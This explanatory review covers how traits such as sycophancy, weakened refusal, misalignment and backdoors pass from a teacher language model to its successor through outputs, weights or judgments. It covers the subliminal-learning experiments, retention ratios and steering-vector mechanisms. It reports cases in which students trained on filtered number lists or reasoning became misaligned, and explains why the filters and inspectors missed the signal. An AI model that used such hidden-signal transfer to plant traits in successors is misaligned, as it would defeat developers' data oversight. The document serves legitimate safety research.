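# How behavioral traits persist or shift between successive AI models: the empirical evidence

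## What counts as a generation, a trait and a faithful copy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by processing large amounts of text. People wrote most of that text at first, but earlier language models now write a growing share of it. Developers also use existing models to grade and filter the material that a new model learns from. A habit of the older model can therefore reappear in the newer one, whether or not the developer intended it. These habits range from trivial ones, such as naming the owl as a favorite animal, to important ones, such as flattering users or answering dangerous requests that the model should refuse.

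A trait is any measurable behavioral tendency. A generation is one step from a model to a successor trained with the first model's outputs, weights or judgments. A lineage is a series of these steps. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, use "lineage" for chains in which each model produces the training data for the next. Here, the term also covers chains that pass on weights or judgments.

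Anyone who plans to use the current model to build or check the next one wants to know how much of a trait survives each step and how often a model and its successor make the same mistakes. Both can be expressed as numbers, but it is harder to say how well the available evidence establishes them.

### How one model enters the making of the next

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge collection of documents. At this point the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a pretrained model and one with further training respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's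 name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses one fragment at a time. Preference optimization makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, treating each response as a whole. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a reward model, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains.

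LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an inexpensive form of fine-tuning in which the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. A system prompt is an instruction that the model receives before the user's messages, and it requires no training. It can change behavior so much that a trait score is hard to interpret without knowing which system prompt was used.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Experimenters usually fine-tune both from the same starting model, called the base model, which may already have been trained for chat. Vo and colleagues list several ways in which outputs become training data in practice: developers generate synthetic text in bulk, refine a model on its own outputs, or fine-tune a pretrained model on data that its chat-trained counterpart wrote. Model outputs can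 also enter training data unplanned, since text scraped from the web contains more and more machine writing. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in its system card of June 2026. That phrase doesn't specify which models generated the data or how much of the training data is synthetic.

Weights are a more direct route. When a developer trains an existing model further and releases the result as a new version, that version keeps the old one's traits unless the new training disturbs them. Experimenters can close this route by reinitialization, starting every generation from the same original model so that only the training data carries anything forward. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran chains of both designs in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. A result from one design is weak evidence about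 the other until someone tests it there.

Outsiders are least likely to notice when an earlier model influences its successor through judgments. Roe and colleagues point out that earlier models enter preference optimization either by writing the candidate responses or by ranking and selecting them. A model that only ranks responses writes none of them, but its preferences determine which text the successor learns to imitate. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a long statement of the values and conduct it wants from the model, it said that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses, and that all of this can go into training future versions.

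Real pipelines mix the routes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developers prepared examples for fine-tuning on long documents by sampling several completions per prompt from an open-weights model (one that anybody can download). A judge graded the open-ended tasks against rubrics for correctness, completeness and grounding in the document. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a case that is easy to misclassify. Its developers fine-tuned a preliminary model, used it to find the decisions at which failed attempts at a task tended to go wrong, and then trained the final model afresh from the pretrained weights. This step counts as a generation because the preliminary model's judgments shaped the final model's training data, even though no weights passed between them.

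A newly pretrained model that shares only its developer's methods with an earlier model does not count as its next generation. The two may behave alike simply because they have the same data suppliers, human raters and written guidelines. Claude's constitution, for example, could make two Claude models decline the same request even if neither had supplied training examples for the other. Such likeness may be just as important in practice, but it comes from a common cause and so is not evidence of how faithfully one model copies another. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a likeness comes from copying or from a common cause. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of Anthropic's public data summary, concludes that Anthropic on the whole describes its training data only at a high level. A comparison of two released versions therefore measures the combined effect of everything that connects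 them.

### How researchers score a trait

The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers give it many prompts and repeat each one. Vo and colleagues asked each model in their chains 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that contained "owl", "owls" or "owlet". This keyword rule is easy to apply and anyone can rerun it, but it would also count an answer that rejects the owl. Vo and colleagues therefore had a human annotator and a panel of seven other language models rate 340 answers without seeing how the rule had classified them.

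Many traits can't be detected by looking for a particular word, so researchers give a judge model instructions for grading the answers. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each response from 1 to 100 for the strength of traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). It scored coherence separately, because a model can score high on a trait while writing incoherently. Judge scores also vary from run to run, so Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if its score rose by at least 15 points over the first trained model in the chain. A judge may also have biases, which repeated scoring doesn't remove.

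These scores mean little without an untreated control. Some models name the owl now and then with no special training, and fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's behavior a little. A student should therefore be compared with a control student, which starts from the same base model and gets the same kind of training from an unaltered teacher. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained such control students and found that they drifted slightly from their unaltered teachers. An experimenter who compared the treated student only with the original model would have counted that drift as inheritance.

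### The retention ratio

The retention ratio, or fidelity, puts these pieces together:

retention ratio = (student − control student) / (teacher − untreated teacher)

König and colleagues use a transfer ratio, which divides the student's shift beyond what the training would have caused anyway by the shift that the treatment caused in the teacher. A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's shift passed to the student, and 1 means that all of it did. The ratio exceeds 1 when the student shifts more than the teacher, and it can also be negative.

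In an invented example, an untreated teacher answers 5% of harmful requests and an altered teacher answers 65%. The control student answers 8% and the treated student 38%. The treated student's departure from the control student is 30 points and the teacher's departure is 60, so the ratio is 0.5. Comparing the treated student with the untreated teacher instead would give 33 points and a ratio of 0.55.

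The ratio is unreliable when the treatment barely changed the teacher. If the treatment added one harmful answer in a hundred, and the student also gave one more than its control, the ratio is 1 but rests on only two answers. König and colleagues mark their own estimate as unreliable where the denominator is that small. Scores at the top of the scale are also a problem. A teacher that names the owl every time scores 100% however strongly training has fixed the preference, so two teachers with the same score may have preferences of quite different strengths to pass on.

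### From one copy to a chain

The simplest model of a lineage applies the same ratio at every step:

x(t+1) = b + r(x(t) − b) + noise

Here x(t) is the trait score at generation t, b is the baseline score an untreated model would have, and r is the retention ratio. Each successor keeps a fraction r of its parent's distance from the baseline, plus or minus a little random noise. Without the noise, the score after n generations is b + rⁿ(x(0) − b).

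Suppose the baseline is 20% and the first model shows the trait 100% of the time. With r = 0.9, the next model shows it 92% of the time, and the rate falls to about 48% after ten generations. With r = 0.5, the rate falls to 60% after one generation and to about 20% after ten, which is indistinguishable from the baseline.

| Retention ratio r | After 1 generation | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
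| 0.5 | 60% | about 20% |
| 0.85 | 88% | about 36% |
| 0.9 | 92% | about 48% |
| 0.95 | 96% | about 68% |

The rows around 0.9 show that such a forecast needs a precise estimate of the ratio. An error of 0.05 changes the score by 4 points after one step, which a small experiment could easily miss, and by 12 to 20 points after ten steps. At r = 1 the trait would persist indefinitely, and above 1 it would grow until it reached the end of the scale.

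Random changes also fade more slowly when the ratio is high, so the trait varies more around its baseline. If chance moves the trait by about 2 points each generation, the typical spread over a long chain is 2.3 points with r = 0.5 and 4.6 points with r = 0.9.

Researchers who study cultural transmission use the same arithmetic. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) pass a text along a chain of models, with no retraining between them, and fit a straight line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first. If the line has intercept I and slope s, texts drift from either side toward a resting point at I/(1 − s). This point is b in the equation above. If the ratio r were constant, the slope over a chain of n steps would be rⁿ.

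All this assumes that r and b are constant. In real chains the ratio varies, so Vo and colleagues compute a separate one for each step. The baseline can also change, for instance when a developer switches to a newly pretrained base model partway through a lineage.

### Correlations between a model and its successor

Unlike a retention ratio, which follows one trait, the parent-child correlation covers many traits or prompts at once and measures how well the parent's scores predict the child's. If a parent scores 10, 30, 50 and 70 on four traits and its child scores 15, 25, 35 and 45, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the differences between the traits have halved. When the correlation is high, a developer can use an audit of the parent to decide where to look first in the child, but not to determine how strong each trait will be. The correlation can also be high between unrelated models,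 because nearly every model refuses some prompts, so a fair test compares the parent-child correlation with correlations between unrelated pairs.

The shared-error correlation matters most to someone who uses one model to check another. It measures how much more often two models make the same mistakes than their accuracies alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

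k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question here if both are right or both are wrong. For independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions by chance, including 1% where both are wrong. If they agree on 91% instead, k is 0.5 and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. A model checking the other's answers is then also wrong on 55% of the other's errors, compared with 10% if the two were independent.

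Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, even though the difference would alert a reviewer. Goel and colleagues' version counts them as disagreement and also considers the probability each model gives to each answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with four options, models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would match one third of the time.

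Kim and colleagues also point out that a judge with no answer key passes a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and marks down a right answer where it is itself mistaken. Goel and colleagues argue that a student gains from a teacher's annotations largely because their knowledge differs, so a teacher that shares the student's errors helps it less.

The step correlation measures whether the shifts at successive generations of a lineage tend to go in the same direction. Interpreting it requires allowing for the pull toward the baseline b. A strong trait that fades toward b moves downward at every step, so decay alone can look like a trend in the errors. In a chain that only fluctuates around b, successive shifts tend to go in opposite directions, because a chance rise tends to be followed by a fall. The step correlation of such a chain in the simple model is −(1 − r)/2, or −0.25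 when r is 0.5. The informative correlation is the one that remains in the noise after the pull toward the baseline is removed.

That remainder determines whether small changes cancel or accumulate across successive models. Suppose r is 1 and each generation shifts a trait by 2 points. Over ten generations, shifts in random directions typically add up to about 6 points, while shifts in the same direction add up to 20. A developer who compares each model only with its immediate parent would see a 2-point shift at every step in both cases, and the scatter in a judge model's scores can easily hide a shift that small.

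## Single-step experiments: traits passed on through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that doesn't show the trait. They call this subliminal learning. For example, they trained a student on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model, and the student began to name the owl as its favorite animal. Each experiment covers one generation, and the student starts from the unaltered base model. The work appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in Nature in April 2026, under the title *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

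### The owl experiment and its controls

Cloud and colleagues gave a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that broke a strict format, which left only sequences such as "285, 574, 384". Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these sequences. The student never received the system prompt, and its fine-tuning data contained no mention of owls. Afterward, they asked the student for its favorite animal, wording the question in many different ways.

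The researchers compared the student with the original model and with a control student trained on numbers from the same model without the system prompt. The student named its teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). EFE's report *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados* gives these figures for the owl and adds that the rate rose considerably across ten animals and trees. A retention ratio would also require the teacher's own rate. If the teacher named the owl every time with the system prompt and 12% of the time without it, the ratio would be (60 − 12)/(100 − 12), or about 0.55.

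The two students had the same starting weights and the same kind of training. They differed only in whether the model that wrote their numbers had been instructed to love owls. If the gap between them is larger than the usual variation between repeated runs, that instruction must have caused it.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the procedure with a misaligned teacher that gave harmful or malicious answers to a wide range of questions. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that this time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still gave unethical and dangerous answers more often. Hughes (2026) quotes one such answer in the headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

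Two other versions of the experiment are closer to what developers do. In one, the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers, and the student again picked up the teacher's preference. In the other, teachers wrote out their reasoning on math problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer through unobjectionable reasoning. The student of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while the students of aligned teachers did not.

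*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that numbers produced a stronger effect than code or reasoning. Many follow-up experiments use numbers, so their results may overstate the effect of code and reasoning, which developers are more likely to use as training data.

### Whether the filter missed something

Scientific American reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected a simpler explanation, that the filter had let through material with a meaningful connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues had looked for such material by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and showing a model examples in its prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell better than chance which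 ones went with a trait.

Simple statistical methods do little better. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a basic classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Someone who has the original model can still find the trait in the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to write the same numbers. In 18 of 20 searches, the prompt they found named the teacher's animal. They also recovered the trait from some datasets that had not changed the student. Training data may therefore carry a trait even when the student doesn't change, and a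 different training method might still bring the trait out.

Experiments with students built on a different base model answer Hickok better. If the numbers had a general association with owls, any capable model should learn it. But when a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano generated the numbers, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano acquired the trait and one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did not. Transfer between different GPT models also mostly failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model's weights. The Nature version limits the effect to base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched". This limit may apply mainly to narrow data such as number lists, because Hu and colleagues cite later work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of prompts.

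The base-model result suggests that whether the effect occurs between successive models depends on how developers build the new one. Fine-tuning an old checkpoint on a sibling model's outputs meets the conditions under which the effect appears. Those conditions are mostly absent when developers pretrain a new model from scratch and then train it on the old model's outputs, though it can still learn whatever those outputs show openly.

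### Other models and other traits

Nobody can now rerun the main experiment exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-4.x fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues used. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced and extended the part that used open-weights models. For each trait, they collected 30,000 answers from the teacher, filtered them, reduced the set to 10,000 and trained students on it with LoRA. They tested preferences for actors and politicians as well as animals, and used chess moves as well as numbers as training data.

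The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did, so their retention ratios would be negative. This happened even though the teachers got their traits in the same way.

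Training on the animal data also changed the form of Qwen's answers. Around 99% of the control students' replies named a single animal, as the question asked, compared with about 50% of the treated students' replies. Some of the treated students' other replies expressed the preference in a different form, so the measured size of the trait depends partly on how an experimenter counts them.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students per trait, but all five used the same 10,000 examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which disputes how general the effect is, reports that the random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance elements, matters much more when generating the data than when training the student. The reproduction's confidence intervals therefore leave out what is probably the larger source of variation, and some of the differences between animals may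 come from chance in the one batch of numbers generated for each.

Favorite animals are very different from the traits that worry developers, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they studied were simplistic. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of more complicated traits: better letter counting, an ability to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a backdoor (a hidden behavior that appears only on a particular cue) and a tendency to hack while acting as an agent. The paper presents these results as proof that such transfer can happen and warns that the effect is sensitive to the exact setup.

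The causal conclusion is secure for one step, but only under narrow conditions. The experimenters give the teacher an unusually strong trait, train the student only on that teacher's outputs, usually 10,000 examples, and test the student immediately. A commercial successor learns from many sources and goes through much more training before release, any of which might dilute or hide the trait. Single-step experiments also can't show whether the same fraction of the trait would survive a second step.

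### How much of a weakened refusal passes on

A rise from 12% to 60% shows that a trait passed on, but it is hard to compare with results for other traits and models. König and colleagues measured the teacher as well as the student, and they studied a trait with more practical importance, refusing harmful requests. They used two chat models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

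König and colleagues weakened each teacher's tendency to refuse by five different amounts. The altered and unaltered teachers answered the same 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers kept only the prompts for which both answers were usable. They trained one student on each set of answers and gave every model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was unsafe. The transfer ratio is again the student's shift relative to its control, divided by the teacher's shift.

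At the strongest setting, the altered Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 requests and the unaltered teacher to 4. The altered teacher's student gave unsafe answers to 60 and the control student to 6. The ratio of the student's increase to the teacher's is therefore (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 54/88, or 0.61.

| Refusal weakened | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
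|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Degree 1 | 4% | 3% | 0.33 | 5% | 7% | 1.00 |
| Degree 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Degree 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Degree 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Degree 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The ratios at degree 1, including Qwen's 1.00, are unreliable because the teachers had barely changed. From degree 2 onward, Qwen's student becomes steadily less safe as its teacher does. Llama's student hardly changes until the teacher has lost nearly all its refusals, and then jumps from 5% to 25%. The contrast is clearest at degree 3, where both teachers had moved by about 50 points, but Qwen's student had moved by 19 points and Llama's by 3.

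König and colleagues hypothesize that Llama's safety training resists the signal in the data until the signal becomes strong enough. Whatever the cause, no single retention ratio describes Llama. A ratio estimated from a moderately altered teacher would be close to zero, which is far too low for a severely altered one.

The ratios may rise partly because the teacher's score cannot exceed 100%. Between degrees 4 and 5, Llama's teacher rose only from 94% to 97%, because it had almost no refusals left to lose, while its student gained 8 points. If the teacher kept changing internally in ways its score could not register, the ratio would rise even though the student copied it no more faithfully. König and colleagues prefer the degree 4 ratio of 0.25 as their Llama estimate because 19% of the teacher's outputs at degree 5 were degenerate text.

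A hundred prompts give only coarse estimates. If we treat the prompts as independent draws, a rough calculation gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.75 for Qwen's 0.61, and of zero to about 0.75 for the 0.32 at degree 2. These ranges don't include variation between students, because König and colleagues trained only one student per condition. The measurements are far too imprecise to support a forecast over many generations.

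It is also unclear exactly what the students copied. The teachers answered harmless prompts in ordinary prose, which has more room for visible clues than a list of numbers. A teacher that refuses less may also hedge less, and a filter for broken or repetitive text wouldn't remove that difference. Some of the effect could also come from general damage to the teacher. König and colleagues did not check this by training students from teachers disturbed equally strongly in some way unrelated to refusal, a comparison they say still needs to be made.

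### When a different trait appears in the student

All these experiments test whether the student acquires the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) also tests for other traits. Zhao and Zhong gave each teacher a love of one of 30 colors, animals or cities, trained a separate student for each, and measured how the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers had changed.

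The results form a trait-transfer matrix, a table with a row for each teacher's trait and a column for each answer the student might give. (Their figures swap the two, so the teachers run across the top.) The entry for teacher trait z and answer z′ is:

SL(z, z′) = average over ten questions of log [ p(z′ after training) / p(z′ before training) ]

The logarithm is natural, so a gain of 1 means the answer has become about 2.7 times as likely. The diagonal holds the cases where the teacher's trait and the student's answer match, such as an emerald-loving teacher and the answer "emerald". Earlier experiments measured only this diagonal.

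Zhao and Zhong filled in such tables under 30 conditions, with five models and several kinds of data, including numbers, code and math solutions. In 678 of the 900 combinations of a teacher and a condition (75.3%), another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that favored emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 508 cases, a competing answer from the same group, such as the same family of hues or the same region of the world, gained more.

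The copying is real but imprecise. The teacher's trait came first in about a quarter of cases, roughly seven times as often as chance would produce. One of its 29 competitors beat it in the other 75.3%, compared with the roughly 97% expected if the trait had no advantage.

A vermilion-loving teacher shows how badly a single score can mislead. These are the results for its student, a Qwen2.5 model trained on numbers:

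| Student's answer | Gain over the control student | Final share of the probability given to the 30 colors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10.89 | 17.03% |
| Scarlet | 6.21 | 82.87% |
| Vermilion | 0.16 | 0.0014% |

The student had moved almost entirely to scarlet and red, two colors close to vermilion, so an experimenter who asked only about vermilion would conclude that almost nothing had passed on. Red became more than 50,000 times as likely as in the control student and scarlet about 500 times as likely, but scarlet still ended up far more probable than red. Logarithmic gains tend to be larger for answers that were very unlikely at first, so the answer with the largest gain is not necessarily the one the student would give.

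A rise in an answer's probability can also reflect an association with the subject instead of a preference for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared students of teachers that loved or hated a particular animal or color. Students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favorite in 9% of answers, and students of owl-hating teachers never did. For the color crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%. Yet the students of the hating teachers gave both answers a higher probability than the base model did. Some of the gains in Zhao and Zhong's matrix could therefore reflect only a stronger association with the subject. Zhao and Zhong scored exact answer strings and did not sample free replies, so their data can't show how many of the gains have this explanation.

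Some of the change in the students has nothing to do with the teacher's trait. Before training, Qwen2.5 gave blue 88.5% of the probability it assigned to the 30 colors. After 43 of the 471 training steps, blue had become less likely in 29 of the 30 students, including the student of the teacher that preferred blue. Differences between the students emerged later. A researcher who measured early and had no control student could easily attribute this common shift to the teacher.

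The related traits that appear in one model only partly predict those that appear in another. Zhao and Zhong averaged the transfers between groups, such as from reds to blues, and correlated these averages across the five models. The median correlations were 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colors and 0.46 for animals. For individual pairs of traits, they fell to 0.32, 0.30 and 0.13. An audit of one model might therefore help a developer choose which family of traits to check in another, but it would poorly predict the exact trait. Each condition used a single training run, so some of the disagreement between models may be due to chance.

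Using the retention ratio means assuming that a trait in the parent affects only the same trait in the child. The matrix makes that doubtful, and a proper forecast would need a ratio for every pair of traits. Even that might not be enough when the teacher has several traits at once. Zhao and Zhong also trained 100 students from teachers instructed to love two colors. In half the pairs, the two colors had similar effects on the model's internal state, and in the other half they had opposed effects. In 58% of the opposed pairs, the student's preference for one color rose above the control and its preference for the other fell below it, compared with 22% of the similar pairs. In about a third of the similar pairs, both preferences fell below the control, even though the teacher had been told to love both colors.

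## Why unrelated data can carry a trait, and when it does not

Training a model on lists of numbers can change its favorite animal because the model uses many of the same weights for both tasks. Shared weights alone don't explain why its preference shifts toward the teacher's favorite rather than another animal. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the direction in an idealized case. Later researchers have tested how far this explanation holds for language models, and their results help show which successors could inherit a trait this way.

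### A guaranteed direction

The theorem applies when the teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher changes only slightly, and the student takes one small training step toward matching the teacher's outputs. That step moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the training inputs are.

The derivation is short if the student minimizes squared loss, the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + D the teacher's weights after its change. Let f(θ) be the list of outputs that a model with weights θ gives on the training inputs. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small D:

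f(θ + D) ≈ f(θ) + JD

The student still has weights θ, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by JD. A training step of size η in the direction that reduces the loss fastest gives:

student's movement ≈ ηJ′JD

Here J′ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The inner product of this movement with D is positive if the two point less than 90 degrees apart:

D · ηJ′JD = η|JD|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It stays still only if JD is zero, meaning the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for those inputs.

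The theorem guarantees little, as an invented model with two weights and one output shows. Its J is (1, 2), so the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. The teacher moves by D = (3, 1), which raises its output by 5. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.5, 1), which is a sixth of the teacher's change in the first weight and all of its change in the second. If the teacher had moved by (2, −1), its output would have stayed the same and the student would not have moved at all. The theorem therefore constrains the direction of the student's movement but not its size, so it does not imply any retention ratio.

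Moving toward the teacher's weights does not always strengthen the teacher's trait. Suppose the trait's strength is the first weight minus the second. The teacher's move of (3, 1) strengthens the trait by 2, but the student's move of (0.5, 1) weakens it by 0.5. This reversal can't happen if the teacher's change was one small training step on the trait, because that step points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. Real teachers take many steps, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

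The shared start matters because both models then have the same Jacobian, J. If the student starts elsewhere and has a different Jacobian, K, the teacher's change D contributes ηK′JD to the student's movement. The inner product of this contribution with D is η(KD) · (JD), which can be negative. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, also trace the guarantee to identical Jacobians at the shared start. If the two models differ in size, their weights don't correspond.

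### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on labeled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

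The student took about 300 training steps, whereas the theorem covers only one. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would improve the match on the spare outputs with the direction that would improve digit classification. The two directions overlapped on about 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. When the researchers removed the shared component from the updates, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The student had therefore learned to classify digits from the small shared component, which accumulated over many steps.

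Individual runs ended anywhere from 26% to 76%, although they differed only in random choices such as the starting weights and the noise images. So the amount that passes on is hard to predict even in this very simple network.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested whether a student network picks up a teacher's error from outputs on unrelated images. Zhang and Chen trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then trained a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. This copy was the teacher. The student started from the original network and learned only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. An unaltered network never confuses trousers with sandals, so the student's swap rate divided by the teacher's measures how much of the error the student retained. This retention ratio was 0.41 (standard error 0.16) for a small fully connected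 network and about zero for two convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch. It was 0.95 for simulated quantum circuits, the paper's main subject.

Zhang and Chen also calculated how much of the trait-relevant part of D a student could reconstruct from the digit outputs. This share was 0.11 for the fully connected network, about zero for the convolutional ones and 0.73 for the quantum circuit. Ranking the architectures by this share gave the same order as ranking them by retention ratio, but the share was a poor estimate of the ratio itself.

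In their version with spare outputs, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as they changed the teacher more. They attribute the fall to the Jacobian, which no longer describes the teacher well once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. In König and colleagues' chat models, by contrast, the ratio mostly rose with the strength of the alteration, so the pattern in small networks does not reliably predict the pattern in larger ones.

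### How a system prompt gets into the weights

The theorem covers a teacher whose weights have changed. The owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt, so D was zero and the theorem does not strictly apply. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues address this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They argue that the system prompt acts like a constant vector added to the model's internal state, and that fine-tuning builds a similar vector into the student.

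At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behavior. Blank and colleagues calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with a trait-inducing prompt and with a neutral one. They calculated the student's vector as the average change that fine-tuning made to the student's activations.

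The two vectors grew more alike during training. Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors caused the transfer. When they removed the teacher's vector while a prompted teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a teacher with no trait prompt, students acquired it. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the trait from the finished student. These results are good causal evidence that the vector accounts for much of the transfer, though not all of it in Qwen2.5-7B.

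This account also helps predict which traits pass on. Of 16 animal traits, students mostly acquired those that Blank and colleagues could induce in the original model by adding the vector (a correlation of 0.75). They acquired none of the four that could not be induced this way. Students even picked up random vectors, which matched no recognizable trait. A student can therefore inherit an internal change that a behavioral test would miss.

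Most of these teachers got their trait from a prompt, but a released model's habits are usually in its weights. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to love cats, its students named the cat in 19% of answers after nine passes through the data. Students of the prompted teacher did so in 68% of answers after the standard two passes. Experiments with prompted teachers may therefore overstate how strongly traits transfer from one model to the next.

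In the digit experiment, Blank and colleagues trained only the student's bias terms, which, like a steering vector, are constants added to the network's activations. The student's accuracy stayed close to chance, so steering vectors do not explain the digit result. The digit and owl experiments may have different mechanisms.

### Which numbers carry the trait

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, investigated which part of the data carries the trait. Their main finding, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* by Nief, Fu and colleagues, is that the trait depends on a few positions where the biased teacher would choose a different next token, or fragment of text, from the student. Transfer stopped when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training.

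Zur and colleagues proposed earlier that some number tokens are linked to particular animal words, so that making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding these tokens. The decisive tokens they identified fit the steering-vector account. A small shift in the activations would change the model's choice only where two numbers were almost equally likely, which is also where differently biased teachers would diverge. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, which also suggests that the exact choice at each position matters.

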